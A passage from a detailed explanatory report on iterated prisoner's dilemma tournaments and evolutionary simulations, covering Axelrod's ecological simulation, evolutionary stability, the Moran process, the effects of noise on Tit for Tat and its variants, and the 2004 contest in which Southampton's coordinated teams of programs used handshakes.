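The contest had two stages. In the round-robin, each strategy played one match against every other strategy but not against a copy of itself. The evolutionary stage began with 90 copies of each strategy, paired at random, and copies of the same strategy could meet. Each strategy's share of the next generation was proportional to the total points its copies had earned, and the strategy with the most copies after 100 generations won.

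An unnamed strategy by the user malthrin won both stages. It played Tit for Tat until round 98 and then defected in the last two rounds. If an opponent's defections passed a set threshold, it defected for the rest of the match. A similar strategy by Eugine_Nier, which planned to defect only in the last round, came second in both stages. benelliott's Second Chance, which defected in the last three rounds, came third in the round-robin. Six strategies never defected first, and none of them reached the top five.

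Fifteen of the 22 strategies cooperated with one another until at least round 97, so these matches differed only in when the strategies started defecting. The table shows what each timing earns, assuming that all 15 otherwise play Tit for Tat. The last column totals each strategy's points against the other 14.

| When the row strategy starts defecting | vs never | vs last round | vs last two | vs last three | Entrants | Total against the other 14 |
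|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 400 | 396 | 393 | 390 | 6 | 5,555 |
| Last round | 403 | 397 | 393 | 390 | 7 | 5,583 |
| Last two rounds | 400 | 400 | 394 | 390 | 1 | **5,590** |
| Last three rounds | 397 | 397 | 397 | 391 | 1 | 5,558 |

When the length of a match is known, the best time to start defecting is one round before the opponent does. Such a contest therefore tests how well entrants count down and guess when others will stop cooperating, as well as how well they cooperate. Most of these 15 entrants either never defected first or waited until the last round, and only malthrin defected in exactly the last two.

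The timing of the final defections can't fully explain malthrin's win in the round-robin, though. The totals in the table span only 35 points, while giving up on one opponent, Random, was worth about 100, because at these payoffs constant defection averages 4 points a round against Random and Tit for Tat averages 3. The top two strategies both gave up on Random, so their scores reflect that gain as well as the timing of their final defections. Giving up permanently did not guarantee a high score. The six strategies that did so after repeated or early defections averaged 7,144 points, slightly less than the 7,197 averaged by the entries closest to Tit for Tat.

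Cooperation mattered much more than timing for survival in the evolutionary stage. Always Defect, Random and two other strategies had disappeared by generation 6, and three more that defected well before the end were gone by generation 40. All 15 strategies that cooperated until the last few rounds survived to generation 100. Caerbannog's version of Tit for Tat, which forgave 20% of defections and defected in the last round, finished third.

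The organiser then added 11 strategies from readers of a personal blog. In the larger round-robin, malthrin's strategy fell to around 15th place, but it led again after 100 generations of the evolutionary version. The organiser ran a separate simulation of 1,000 generations, in which only three strategies remained by generation 600. Malthrin's had 932 copies, a blog reader's had 692, and Second Chance had 374.

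Second Chance started defecting in round 98, one round before the two leaders, and beat each of them by 397 points to 390. Once the other strategies were gone, this advantage was enough for it to overtake the leaders. By generation 1,000, Second Chance had 1,374 copies and the two former leaders had 625 between them. The most common time to start defecting had moved one round earlier, as backward induction would predict.

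In the discussion below *Prisoner's Dilemma as a Game Theory Laboratory*, the organiser described how far this process might go in an infinite population containing every strategy that plays Tit for Tat up to some round and defects from then on. Strategies that defect only in the last round drive out plain Tit for Tat, then lose to those that defect in the last two, and so on until Always Defect takes over. In the organiser's simulations with 2,000 individuals, the earliest defectors surviving after several hundred generations cooperated until about round 80. Strategies that defected sooner had died out before the population changed enough for them to do well.

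## 1981 to 2018: Scoring by survival instead of by points

In the second stage of the LessWrong contest, successful strategies gained copies. Axelrod had already used this method on the entries to his second tournament. He reasoned that people would be less likely to resubmit programs that had done badly, so he simulated a long series of tournaments in which the number of copies of each program depended on its earlier scores. Researchers have since run tournaments of this kind among language models.

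### Axelrod's ecological simulation

Axelrod started with equal numbers of all 63 programs. He needed no new matches, because his table of pair scores already showed what each program earned against every other. In each generation he averaged a program's scores over the current population, then made its numbers in the next generation proportional to its current numbers multiplied by that average. Biologists call this the replicator rule:

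next share of A = current share of A × (score of A ÷ average score in the population).

Program A's score is the same weighted sum as in a round-robin, except that the weights change every generation. A program's share of the population grows whenever it scores above the average.

Under this rule, the absolute size of the payoffs matters. Adding ten points to every payoff would leave a round-robin ranking unchanged, but it would shrink the percentage differences between scores, so the shares would change more slowly. Axelrod noted that nothing else in *The Evolution of Cooperation* relied on the payoffs in this way. He called the simulation "ecological" rather than evolutionary because it had no mutation to introduce new strategies.

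The 11 lowest-ranking programs shrank to half their initial numbers within five generations. By generation 50, the bottom third of the field had almost disappeared and most of the middle third had started to shrink. Harrington's program, which had come eighth in the round-robin despite defecting first, kept growing for about 200 generations. By then the programs it exploited were dying out, and by generation 1,000 it had died out too. Tit for Tat held first place throughout and was still growing faster than any other program at the end.

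### One table of scores, two winners

The replicator rule can change which strategy wins, as the three-entrant field from the start of this report shows. Tit for Tat, Always Cooperate and Always Defect each begin with a third of the population and play 200-round matches.

| Generation | Tit for Tat: share | Always Cooperate: share | Always Defect: share | Tit for Tat: score | Always Cooperate: score | Always Defect: score |
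|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% | 466 | 400 | **468** |
| 2 | 34.9% | 30.0% | 35.1% | **459** | 390 | 441 |
| 3 | 37.2% | 27.0% | 35.8% | **456** | 385 | 418 |
| 5 | 43.7% | 22.7% | 33.5% | **466** | 399 | 384 |
| 10 | 67.7% | 20.3% | 12.0% | **552** | 528 | 365 |
| 16 | 78.3% | 20.8% | 0.9% | **596** | 594 | 370 |

Always Defect wins the first generation, as it did in the round-robin. But Always Cooperate's share then falls from 33% to 30%, which lowers Always Defect's score by about 27 points per match, and Tit for Tat scores highest in the second generation. Always Defect's share still rises slightly in that generation because its 441 points are above the population's average of 432, but it falls in every generation after the third. Tit for Tat ends up with about 79% of the population and Always Cooperate with the other 21%.

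The replicator rule keeps the strategies, payoffs and match length of the round-robin, but it increasingly rewards performance against the strategies that have survived instead of against all the original entrants.

### Which strategies survive depends on which are available

Nachbar (1989), in *The evolution of cooperation in the finitely repeated prisoner's dilemma*, traced the success of cooperation in Axelrod's simulation to the limited set of strategies. Axelrod's 63 programs had a range of cooperative equilibria, in which no player can gain by switching strategy, but no equilibrium of pure defection. Backward induction allows only pure defection in equilibrium when every strategy is available. In Nachbar's new simulations, which kept this equilibrium of the finite game, cooperation eventually died out, though it could last for long periods first, as it did in the extended LessWrong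 simulations.

Linster's reruns used an infinitely repeated game, which answered the objection about match length, but Tit for Tat's victory in them was modest. According to Binmore, it made up only a little more than a sixth of the mixture of strategies that survived. Brembs (1996), in *Chaos, cheating and cooperation*, was therefore wrong to write that Tit for Tat had taken over the whole population in Axelrod's simulation.

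The starting shares also mattered. When Linster varied them systematically, Tit for Tat was the most common survivor only about a quarter of the time. Binmore contrasted this with Tit for Tat's five wins in Axelrod's six tests, but those tests were reweighted round-robins, so the two figures do not measure the same thing.

Linster studied players represented by simple machines with at most two internal states in *Evolutionary stability in the infinitely repeated prisoners' dilemma*. Each state specifies a move, and the opponent's move determines which state comes next. There are exactly 26 such strategies, so a researcher can enter them all. Binmore reports that Grim Trigger, which never forgives a defection, ended up with more than half the population from a wide range of starting shares. This counts against Axelrod's advice to forgive.

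Binmore also disputed the lesson Axelrod drew from Harrington's program, that exploiters eventually destroy the strategies they depend on. He agreed that Always Defect does this, but offered Tat for Tit as a counterexample. Tat for Tit is a version of Win-Stay, Lose-Shift that opens with a defection. It defects until the opponent also defects, then cooperates until the opponent defects again. In 200 rounds it earns 1,000 points against Always Cooperate, just as Always Defect does. But two copies of Tat for Tit defect together once and then cooperate, so each earns 598 points, while two copies of Always Defect earn only 200 each.

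If Tat for Tit replaces Always Defect in the three-entrant field, it scores 667 points in the first generation, against 532 for Tit for Tat, and eventually takes over the whole population. Once Always Cooperate has gone, Tat for Tit and Tit for Tat earn only about 400 points each when they meet, so the strategy with more copies of itself to play against has the advantage. The share of the population that either needs to win is very close to half. An exploiter can therefore survive after the strategies it exploits have died out, if it cooperates with its own copies.

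Reciprocators like Tit for Tat did worse in longer simulations with mutation. In 1987, Axelrod ran 40 simulations of 50 generations each, and strategies that began by trying to exploit the opponent were thriving at the end of 11 of them. He expected these strategies to fade once few easily exploited opponents were left. But Binmore reports that the economist Daniel Probst ran many more simulations for much longer and found that the reciprocators' early success was temporary and the exploitative strategies won in the long run.

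### Evolutionary stability and harmless mutants

A strategy is evolutionarily stable if, once everyone uses it, a small group of newcomers using any other strategy will do worse than the natives. The biologists John Maynard Smith and George Price introduced the idea in 1973. If S is the native strategy and M the newcomers' strategy, one of two conditions must hold for every possible M:

- V(S|S) > V(M|S), so natives do better than newcomers in matches against natives; or
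- V(S|S) = V(M|S) and V(S|M) > V(M|M), so the two tie against natives but natives do better against newcomers.

Axelrod used a weaker test called collective stability, which requires only that a strategy be a best reply to itself. Tit for Tat passes at the standard payoffs when w is at least 2/3. It is not evolutionarily stable, however, because every match among Tit for Tat and Always Cooperate players earns both sides the same score, so neither condition above holds. This contradicts Axelrod's statement that collective and evolutionary stability are equivalent for nice strategies.

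Always Cooperate does no harm by itself in a population of Tit for Tat players, but it can become common by chance. In 200-round matches, a lone Always Defect player earns 204 points against each Tit for Tat player and 1,000 against each Always Cooperate player, while those players earn about 600 per match. Always Defect therefore does better than both once Always Cooperate makes up about half of the population. García and van Veelen (2018), in *No Strategy Can Win in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, call this an indirect invasion, because Always Defect succeeds only after a harmless mutant, Always Cooperate, has spread.

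Boyd and Lorberbaum (1987), in *No pure strategy is evolutionarily stable in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma game*, showed that this problem affects every pure strategy, meaning one that makes no random choices. None is evolutionarily stable if the players are likely enough to meet again. For this to hold, according to Brembs, the probability of meeting again, w, must be greater than the smaller of (T − R)/(T − P) and (P − S)/(R − S), which is 1/3 at the standard payoffs.

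The harmless mutant doesn't always need luck to spread, because a rare third strategy can give it an advantage. In Brembs's example, the mutant is Tit for Two Tats and the third strategy is Suspicious Tit for Tat, which plays Tit for Tat but defects in the first round. Suppose mutation keeps Suspicious Tit for Tat at 1% of a population of Tit for Tat players. When those two strategies meet, they take turns defecting, and each earns 500 points over 200 rounds. Tit for Two Tats ignores the opening defection, and both sides then cooperate, so it earns 597. Tit for Two Tats therefore averages almost 600 points across the population, compared with 599 for Tit for Tat, and gradually spreads.

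As Tit for Two Tats spreads, different strategies can invade. A strategy that defects in every other round earns 500 points against Tit for Tat and 800 against Tit for Two Tats, so it averages more than the natives' 600 once Tit for Two Tats makes up more than a third of the population. Tester exploited much the same weakness in Axelrod's second tournament.

The same thing can happen to any pure strategy because it always responds to a given deviation the same way. If w is high enough, some third strategy will deviate and then reward a different response. A mutant that makes that response, but otherwise plays like the natives, will score at least as well as they do and can replace them.

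García and van Veelen simulated populations of 512 and 1,024 in which mutation kept supplying new strategies. The strategies were machines with no limit on the number of states, and the simulations set w at 0.75 and T at 4. Every player started with Always Defect, and cooperation then rose and collapsed repeatedly.

Harmless mutants can also help cooperation return. Suspicious Tit for Tat does as well as Always Defect in a population that always defects, since neither cooperates first. Once Suspicious Tit for Tat is common enough, a strategy that opens with two cooperative moves can spread, because it gets cooperation in return. García and van Veelen argue that cleverer strategies would not end these cycles, and that how much cooperation a population sustains depends more on which mutations tend to appear.

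The instability result also assumes that nobody makes mistakes. *Mistakes allow evolutionary stability in the repeated prisoner's dilemma game* shows that a pure strategy can be evolutionarily stable if every player always has some chance of making a mistake and the strategy is the best response to itself after every possible sequence of moves. Mistakes occasionally produce each of those sequences, so a mutant that responds differently to one of them no longer ties with the natives.

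### The Moran process

The replicator rule describes a population so large that chance has no effect, while the Moran process uses a fixed number of individuals, N. At each step, every individual plays every other. One individual, chosen with probability proportional to its total score, then reproduces, and its offspring replaces an individual chosen at random. Without mutation, one strategy eventually takes over the whole population, which is called fixation.

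If a population contains i individuals of type A and N − i of type B, write f(i) and g(i) for the average scores of the two types. The ratio γ(i) = g(i)/f(i) compares the chance that A loses an individual at the next step with the chance that it gains one. Starting from i individuals, the probability that A takes over is

[1 + γ(1) + γ(1)γ(2) + … + γ(1)γ(2)⋯γ(i − 1)] ÷ [1 + γ(1) + γ(1)γ(2) + … + γ(1)γ(2)⋯γ(N − 1)].

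If A has no advantage or disadvantage, every γ is 1. The numerator then equals i and the denominator equals N, so A's chance of taking over is i/N, its starting share. In a population of 14, a single neutral mutant takes over one time in 14. Researchers use this as a benchmark and say that selection favours a mutant if it takes over more often than a neutral one would.

Applying the formula to Tit for Tat and Always Defect, again with 200-round matches, shows how much population size matters.

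| Population size | Neutral mutant takes over | One Tit for Tat takes over from Always Defect | One Always Defect takes over from Tit for Tat |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 49.4% | 50.6% |
| 3 | 33.3% | 39.5% | 20.5% |
| 7 | 14.3% | 27.7% | 1.1% |
| 14 | 7.1% | 21.5% | 0.01% |

In a population of two, each individual plays only its rival, so Always Defect's 204–199 win gives it a slight advantage. With three individuals, one strategy has two copies, which also play each other. Two copies of Tit for Tat earn 600 points each from that match, while two copies of Always Defect earn 200 each, and this difference is enough to reverse the result.

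### Invaders and resistors among 164 strategies

Knight, Harper and colleagues (2018), in *Evolution reinforces cooperation with the emergence of self-recognition mechanisms*, ran the Moran process on all 13,366 pairs of 164 strategies from the Axelrod-Python library. They left out strategies that used the known length of a match or took too long to run. Populations ranged from 2 to 14 individuals. For each pair, they started with one individual of one strategy among copies of the other and, in even-sized populations, also with an equal split. They repeated each case 1,000 times, using scores from 200-round matches.

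A strategy's rank as an invader depends on how often a single copy of it takes over the population, averaged over all opposing strategies. Its rank as a resistor depends on how often it takes over when it starts with all but one of the places.

| Strategy | Invader rank, N = 2 | Invader rank, N = 3 | Invader rank, N = 14 | Resistor rank, N = 14 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collective Strategy | 1 | 1 | 23 | 1 |
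| Always Defect | 2 | 43 | 101 | 102 |
| TF1 | 7 | 13 | 46 | 2 |
| TF3 | 14 | 4 | 16 | 13 |
| ZD-Extort-4 | 16 | 81 | 145 | 117 |
| Evolved FSM 16 | 31 | 11 | 1 | below 16 |

Always Defect fell from second place to 101st as the population grew. ZD-Extort-4, which is designed to take a larger share of the points than its opponent, fell from 16th to 145th. Both can outscore a single opponent but do badly against copies of themselves.

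The best invader in populations of 14 was Evolved FSM 16, a machine with 16 internal states. A single copy took over the population 21% of the time on average, about three times as often as a neutral mutant. Its designers had trained it to maximise its average score in round-robins, using an evolutionary algorithm, which repeatedly alters strategies and keeps the best. The top seven invaders at this size had all been trained for tournament scores, and they typically did not defect first. A lone invader at first plays only against a strategy other than its own, so scoring well against many different opponents helps it, as it does in a round-robin.

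None of those seven ranked among the top 16 resistors. The three best resistors all used a "handshake", a fixed opening that lets a strategy recognise copies of itself. Collective Strategy cooperates in the first round and defects in the second. If the opponent does the same, Collective Strategy cooperates until the opponent defects again. Otherwise, it defects for the rest of the match.

In a population of 14, a native facing one newcomer plays 12 of its 13 matches against its own copies, so resistance depends mostly on how well a strategy scores against itself. On that alone, Collective Strategy should do slightly worse than Tit for Tat, because the handshake reduces the score between two copies from 600 points to 598. Its advantage comes from how little newcomers score against it. A lone Tit for Tat earns 201 points from each Collective Strategy player, while the natives average 568 points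 per match.

A nice newcomer scores 600 points against a nice native, the same as everyone else does, so it can take over by luck. In populations of 14, for example, Grim Trigger resisted invasion 96% of the time on average, but its median was 92%, about the 93% expected of a neutral strategy. Collective Strategy, which uses a handshake, averaged 99.8%. A handshake keeps out the harmless mutants that undermine Tit for Tat, but it also keeps out strategies that would have cooperated.

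Handshakes also emerged without anyone designing them. Knight and colleagues trained three machines to take over populations that began evenly split between the machine and an opponent. Two of them, TF1 and TF2, developed handshakes and finished second and third among the resistors in populations of 14. TF1 opens by cooperating twice and then defecting. Machines trained for tournament scores had not developed handshakes, which supports Knight and colleagues' view that the handshakes came from the training goal.

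The third machine, TF3, developed no handshake. It was better than the other two at invading but worse at resisting invasion. Unlike theirs, its training included a 1% chance that a move would misfire, but it also had fewer internal states and a smaller training population, so the comparison can't show that this noise caused the differences. The main experiment had no noise. Knight, Harper and colleagues (2017) suggested in the study's preprint that noise might make handshakes less reliable, since one wrong move in the opening could make a strategy treat its own copy as a different strategy.

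## 1985 to 1995: What a small rate of mistakes does to the ranking

Every program in Axelrod's tournaments made exactly the move it chose. Axelrod had tried to allow for errors by telling entrants that Random would compete, but he later wrote in *The Complexity of Cooperation* that this did not deal with players making a move they didn't intend or misreading the other player's move. From 1985 onwards, researchers added such mistakes to the game, and Tit for Tat lost much of its advantage. Others have since added them to tests of language models.

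### How one mistake spreads

Suppose two Tit for Tat players are cooperating when, in round 2, noise turns the first player's cooperation into a defection.

| Round | First player | Second player | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Cooperates | Cooperates | 3, 3 |
| 2 | **Defects by mistake** | Cooperates | 5, 0 |
| 3 | Cooperates | Defects | 0, 5 |
| 4 | Defects | Cooperates | 5, 0 |
| 5 | Cooperates | Defects | 0, 5 |
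| 6 | Defects | **Defects by mistake** | 1, 1 |
| 7 | Defects | Defects | 1, 1 |

In round 3 the second player copies the first player's defection, while the first copies the second's cooperation. They then take turns defecting, and each averages 2.5 points a round instead of 3. Only another mistake can break the pattern, and it is equally likely to lead to mutual cooperation or mutual defection. In round 6 the second player means to cooperate but defects by mistake, which leaves both players defecting. If the first player's move had flipped instead, both would have cooperated from then on.

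Joss's program caused the same alternation in the first tournament by defecting on purpose. Noise can cause it even when both players are trying to cooperate.

### What the mistakes cost

Each move flips with probability e. In a match between two Tit for Tat players, the first player's move in round 1 sets the second player's intended move in round 2, which sets the first player's intended move in round 3, and so on. The match therefore consists of two separate chains of copied moves, and each round contains one move from each chain.

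A move is a cooperation if its chain has flipped an even number of times so far. Each round multiplies the gap between the chance of cooperation and the chance of defection by 1 − 2e. In round t the gap is u = (1 − 2e)^t, so the probability of cooperation is p = (1 + u)/2. Because mistakes in one chain never affect the other, each player's expected score in round t is

3p² + 5p(1 − p) + (1 − p)² = 1 + 3p − p² = 2.25 + u − u²/4.

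Early in the match u is close to 1 and the score is close to 3. As u shrinks towards zero, the score falls to 2.25, which is the average of the four payoffs and also what two Random players earn. Averaging the formula over whole matches gives the following scores.

| Average points per round for two Tit for Tat players | 0.1% noise | 1% noise | 10% noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 rounds | 2.99 | 2.94 | 2.56 |
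| 50 rounds | 2.97 | 2.77 | 2.32 |
| 200 rounds | 2.90 | 2.46 | 2.27 |
| 1,000 rounds | 2.62 | 2.29 | 2.25 |
| No limit | 2.25 | 2.25 | 2.25 |

Molander (1985), in *The Optimal Level of Generosity in a Selfish, Uncertain Environment*, showed that Tit for Tat's performance deteriorates drastically at arbitrarily low levels of noise. This holds in the long run, where the result no longer depends on the error rate. In a match of limited length, the damage depends mainly on how many mistakes the players make. Noise of 0.1% lowers their score per round about as much over 1,000 rounds as noise of 1% does over 100 rounds, and over ten rounds noise of 0.1% has almost no effect. Glynatsi (2017), in *Another side of Tit For Tat*, checked Molander's result with simulated matches of 500 rounds, and Tit for Tat scored about the same against a copy of itself as against Random.

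Noise therefore changes the effect of match length. Longer matches helped Tit for Tat against Always Defect when there was no noise, but mistakes make two copies of Tit for Tat score less, on average, in later rounds than in earlier ones.

### How much to forgive

Molander proposed adding some unconditional generosity. Like Tit for Tat, Generous Tit for Tat cooperates after the opponent cooperates, but it also cooperates after a fraction q of the opponent's defections. A larger q ends feuds sooner, but if q is too large, the opponent can profit by defecting on purpose.

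The limit on q comes from the same two deviations that threatened Tit for Tat when matches ended at random. In a very long match without noise:

- An opponent who always defects earns qT + (1 − q)P a round. This is no better than R if q is at most (R − P)/(T − P), or 1/2 at the standard payoffs.
- An opponent who alternates earns T in one round and qR + (1 − q)S in the next. This is no better than 2R if q is at most 1 − (T − R)/(R − S), or 1/3.

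Alternating is the greater threat, so Generous Tit for Tat can safely forgive up to a third of defections. If the match continues with probability w after each round, the limit falls to 1 − (T − R)/(w(R − S)). This is 26% when w is 0.9 and zero when w is 2/3. At 2/3, even plain Tit for Tat only just deters alternation.

With q at 1/3, a mistaken defection leads to two more defections on average before someone forgives. At 1% noise, two Generous Tit for Tat players average 2.97 points a round in the long run, compared with 2.25 for two Tit for Tat players.

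Molander concluded that a player could be generous without risking exploitation. The limit on q protects against an opponent who tries to maximize its own score, because cooperating then scores at least as well as defecting. But an opponent in a tournament may defect anyway. Scores in very long matches with 1% noise show the difference this makes.

| Points per round earned by the row strategy | vs Tit for Tat | vs Generous Tit for Tat | vs Always Defect |
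|---|---|---|---|
| Tit for Tat | 2.25 | 2.97 | 1.02 |
| Generous Tit for Tat | 2.92 | 2.97 | 0.69 |
| Always Defect | 1.07 | 2.36 | 1.03 |

Generous Tit for Tat scores 0.67 points a round more than Tit for Tat does against Tit for Tat, and 0.33 fewer against Always Defect. In a field of these three strategies, it outscores Tit for Tat unless there are more than about twice as many copies of Always Defect as of Tit for Tat. Whether forgiveness raises a strategy's score depends on how many opponents will resume cooperating when given the chance.

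Axelrod saw generosity exploited at a conference in 1988, when he asked an American and a Soviet defence analyst to play nine rounds in which each move had a one-in-six chance of going wrong. The Soviet player, Sergei Blagovolin, attributed most of the American defections to error. The American, Catherine Kelleher, had expected this and defected deliberately. She scored 25 points to his 15. Axelrod calculated that Tit for Tat with an allowance for one's own mistakes would have earned her 27 and him 22.

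Bendor, Kramer and Stout (1991) ran a new computer tournament with noise to look for strategies that could cope with it. Tit for Tat did rather poorly, while generous strategies did well. They called a strategy generous if it cooperated more than its partners did, so the label depended partly on the partners. Always Cooperate would count as generous against any strategy that exploited it, so generosity in this sense is not enough for a high score. *Properties of Winning Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma Strategies* lists a strategy called Nice and Forgiving among the early ones that did better under noise.

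### Two other ways to recover

Win-Stay, Lose-Shift, also called Pavlov, repeats its last move if it earned 5 or 3 points and switches if it earned 1 or 0. In the notation for strategies that remember one round, it is (1, 0, 0, 1). Contrite Tit for Tat, which the economist Robert Sugden proposed in 1986, plays Tit for Tat, except that after defecting by accident it cooperates even if the opponent retaliates.

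The table shows what happens when the first of two identical players defects by mistake. C means cooperate and D means defect, and the first player's move is on the left.

| | Tit for Tat | Win-Stay, Lose-Shift | Contrite Tit for Tat |
|---|---|---|---|
| The mistake | D, C | D, C | D, C |
| One round later | C, D | D, D | C, D |
| Two rounds later | D, C | C, C | C, C |
| Three rounds later | C, D | C, C | C, C |

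Contrition and Win-Stay, Lose-Shift both restore cooperation two rounds after the mistake. The pair loses 2 points in total with contrition, compared with 5 with Win-Stay, Lose-Shift and an average of 3 with Generous Tit for Tat when q is 1/3.

Contrite Tit for Tat and Win-Stay, Lose-Shift differ much more against other opponents. Always Defect can exploit Contrite Tit for Tat only in the first round, as with Tit for Tat, but it can exploit Win-Stay, Lose-Shift every other round. Win-Stay, Lose-Shift earns nothing when it cooperates, so it switches to defection, earns 1 point, and switches back. Always Defect therefore averages (5 + 1)/2 = 3 points a round, the same as it would have earned by cooperating.

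That tie is a result of the standard payoffs. Defecting against Win-Stay, Lose-Shift scores more than cooperating when T + wP exceeds R + wR. With the standard payoffs, this is true whenever w is below 1. If T is 4 instead of 5, it is true only when w is below 1/2, so the case against Win-Stay, Lose-Shift is much weaker when the temptation to defect is slightly smaller.

Win-Stay, Lose-Shift also recovers badly when it plays Tit for Tat. After a mistake by either side, the two repeat a three-round cycle until another mistake breaks it: Win-Stay, Lose-Shift defects alone, then both defect, then Tit for Tat defects alone. Each averages 2 points a round during the cycle, less than the 2.5 that two Tit for Tat players earn when they alternate defections.

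### The simulations of 1992 and 1993

The mathematicians Martin Nowak and Karl Sigmund studied which strategies would spread if successful ones multiplied. Their 1992 simulation, which Brembs describes, began with 100 strategies in equal numbers. Each strategy had one probability of cooperating after the opponent cooperated and another after the opponent defected. Nowak and Sigmund drew 99 of the strategies at random and added one close to Tit for Tat, with probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01. Matches had no end, and strategies dropped out when their share of the population fell too low.

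At first, strategies close to Always Defect spread by exploiting the most forgiving ones. Once few forgiving strategies were left, the defectors earned little, and the strategy close to Tit for Tat took over. A more generous strategy then replaced it because it lost less from the random defections that every strategy made.

This outcome depended on the one strategy that Nowak and Sigmund had added by hand. According to Discover's *Forgiveness Math*, their first runs favoured cooperation only because a faulty random number generator had produced too many strategies like Tit for Tat. After Nowak corrected it, Always Defect kept winning. Cooperation returned when they gave a strategy like Tit for Tat as little as 1% of the starting population. Generous Tit for Tat loses too much to defectors to displace them by itself, so it needed a strict retaliator to do so first. Tit for Tat filled that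 role but ended with hardly any share of the population.

Nowak and Sigmund (1993), in *A strategy of win-stay, lose-shift that outperforms tit-for-tat*, let strategies respond to both players' last moves, not just the opponent's. They ran 40 simulations, each starting with a population that played at random, and introduced a new mutant about every 100 generations. According to Brembs, a strategy close to Win-Stay, Lose-Shift eventually took over in more than 80% of the runs.

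Nowak and Sigmund argued that Win-Stay, Lose-Shift succeeds because it corrects mistakes and exploits unconditional cooperators. If it defects by accident against Always Cooperate, it earns 5 points and keeps defecting. Always Cooperate can spread among Tit for Tat players, which then lets defectors invade, but it cannot spread among Win-Stay, Lose-Shift players.

The surviving strategies were not exact copies of Win-Stay, Lose-Shift. Brembs reports one that cooperated after 94.6% of mutual defections instead of nearly all of them. Because Always Defect only just breaks even against pure Win-Stay, Lose-Shift, cooperating slightly less often after mutual defection can be enough to keep defectors out.

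### Axelrod's old field with noise

Axelrod did no systematic work on noise until he read the 1993 paper, which made him feel "a little protective" of Tit for Tat. He wanted to know how Win-Stay, Lose-Shift would do against the varied programs of his second tournament. He and the game theorist Jianzhong Wu rebuilt all 63 programs and gave every move a 1% chance of switching from cooperation to defection or the reverse. They tested four new strategies against these programs, averaged the scores over 20 runs, and published the results in *How to Cope with Noise in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Wu and Axelrod, 1995).

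| New strategy | Result against the 63 original programs |
|---|---|
| Generous Tit for Tat, forgiving 10% of defections | Outscored all 63 |
| Contrite Tit for Tat | Outscored all but 5 |
| Win-Stay, Lose-Shift with 10% forgiveness | Scored below 48 |
| Win-Stay, Lose-Shift | Scored below 55 |

The two versions of Tit for Tat did well at every noise level from 0.1% to 10%, but the two versions of Win-Stay, Lose-Shift did not. The generous version of Tit for Tat did slightly better than the contrite one at low noise levels and slightly worse above 1%.

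According to Wu and Axelrod, Win-Stay, Lose-Shift did poorly because it cooperates after mutual defection, which rewards opponents for defecting. Its three-round cycle with Tit for Tat probably hurt it too, since many people had designed their entries to resemble Tit for Tat. In Nowak and Sigmund's simulations, by contrast, a successful strategy increasingly played its own copies, and Win-Stay, Lose-Shift recovers quickly from mistakes when it plays itself.

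The order changed again when Wu and Axelrod let successful strategies multiply. They began with equal shares of all 67 strategies and ran the simulation for 2,000 generations. Both versions of Win-Stay, Lose-Shift had fallen below one millionth of the population by generation 100. Harrington's program did well for a few hundred generations and then declined, as it had without noise. Generous Tit for Tat had some early success but faded. Contrite Tit for Tat led by generation 1,000 and had a 97% share at the end.

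Wu and Axelrod explained the change by the kinds of mistakes that generosity and contrition can repair. Generosity can end a feud whichever player started it, but contrition repairs only a player's own mistakes. If Tit for Tat defects by accident against Contrite Tit for Tat, the two keep retaliating until another mistake occurs. Generosity was therefore more useful against the original programs, most of which could not repair their own mistakes. As those programs disappeared, the remaining opponents increasingly corrected their own mistakes, and forgiving deliberate defections lost points for little benefit.

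### What the objection establishes

The noise studies refute the idea that Tit for Tat is the best strategy whatever the conditions, and they discredit its rule of answering every defection one for one. They do less damage to Axelrod's broader advice. In *The Evolution of Cooperation* he had already suggested two ways to stop a feud: answering a defection with slightly less than was received (generosity) and accepting retaliation after defecting by accident (contrition). Both winners in Wu and Axelrod's study still reward cooperation and punish most defections.

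The comparison with the original entrants is also somewhat unfair. People wrote those 63 programs for a contest without noise, whereas Wu and Axelrod's new strategies were designed to recover from accidental defections. Generous Tit for Tat's first place shows that a known weakness in the old field was worth repairing, but not how the strategy would have ranked if all the contestants had prepared for noise, as they had prepared for Tit for Tat in 1980. The ecological simulation comes closer to such a contest, but it could select only among strategies already present. Researchers have since rerun the second tournament with noise and much larger fields.

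The success of Win-Stay, Lose-Shift also depended on which strategies were available. The strategies in Nowak and Sigmund's 1993 simulations responded only to the two players' previous moves, so none could distinguish a justified punishment from an unprovoked defection. *Equal Pay for all Prisoners / The Logic of Contrition* (Boerlijst, Nowak and Sigmund, 1997) gave every player a "standing" that recorded this difference. A player who defects without provocation falls into bad standing and regains good standing by cooperating. Contrite Tit for Tat defects only when it is in good standing and its opponent is not.

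Boerlijst and colleagues ran 100 simulations that each started with a population of Always Defect players, with a 0.1% error rate and the temptation payoff, T, set at 5.5. Contrite Tit for Tat or strategies close to it won 79 of them, and a related strategy that also uses standing won the other 21. With T at 3.5, the payoffs suited Win-Stay, Lose-Shift, but it and its relatives won only 20 runs, while Contrite Tit for Tat and its close relatives won 71.

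All of those simulations assumed that players sometimes make the wrong move but always see correctly what happened. Contrite Tit for Tat depends on this assumption. If one of two Contrite Tit for Tat players misreads the other's cooperation as a defection, it defects in the next round and treats this as justified. The other player sees an unprovoked defection and retaliates, which the first player treats as a new offence. They then take turns defecting, as two Tit for Tat players would, and average 2.5 points a round. Two Win-Stay, Lose-Shift players recover from the same misreading after one round in which only one of them defects and one round in which both do, because their next moves do not depend on who was to blame.

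## 2004 to 2015: Colluding entries, extortion and the choice between points and wins

Earlier contests limited each researcher to one program. In 2004 Graham Kendall, Paul Darwen and Xin Yao organised a contest to mark twenty years since *The Evolution of Cooperation* and invited people to enter several programs each. A group from the University of Southampton supplied half the field and took the top three places. In 2012 a mathematical discovery about how to outscore an opponent revived a different dispute, over whether tournaments should reward points or matches won.

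### The Southampton team

The 2004 contest attracted 223 programs and had several leagues. The first league had no noise, and the second ran the same programs with noise. Rogers, Dash and colleagues entered four teams of 28 programs, 112 in all, as they describe in *Coordinating team players within a noisy Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma tournament* (2007). Each team had a leader that was meant to win and helpers that gave up points to help it do so.

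Like Collective Strategy, each program began every match with a handshake, a fixed sequence of moves that it played whatever the opponent did. Leaders and helpers had different sequences. After the opening, the programs played as follows:

- Two helpers cooperated with each other for the rest of the match.
- A helper that recognised its leader cooperated in every round while the leader defected, so the leader earned 5 points a round and the helper nothing.
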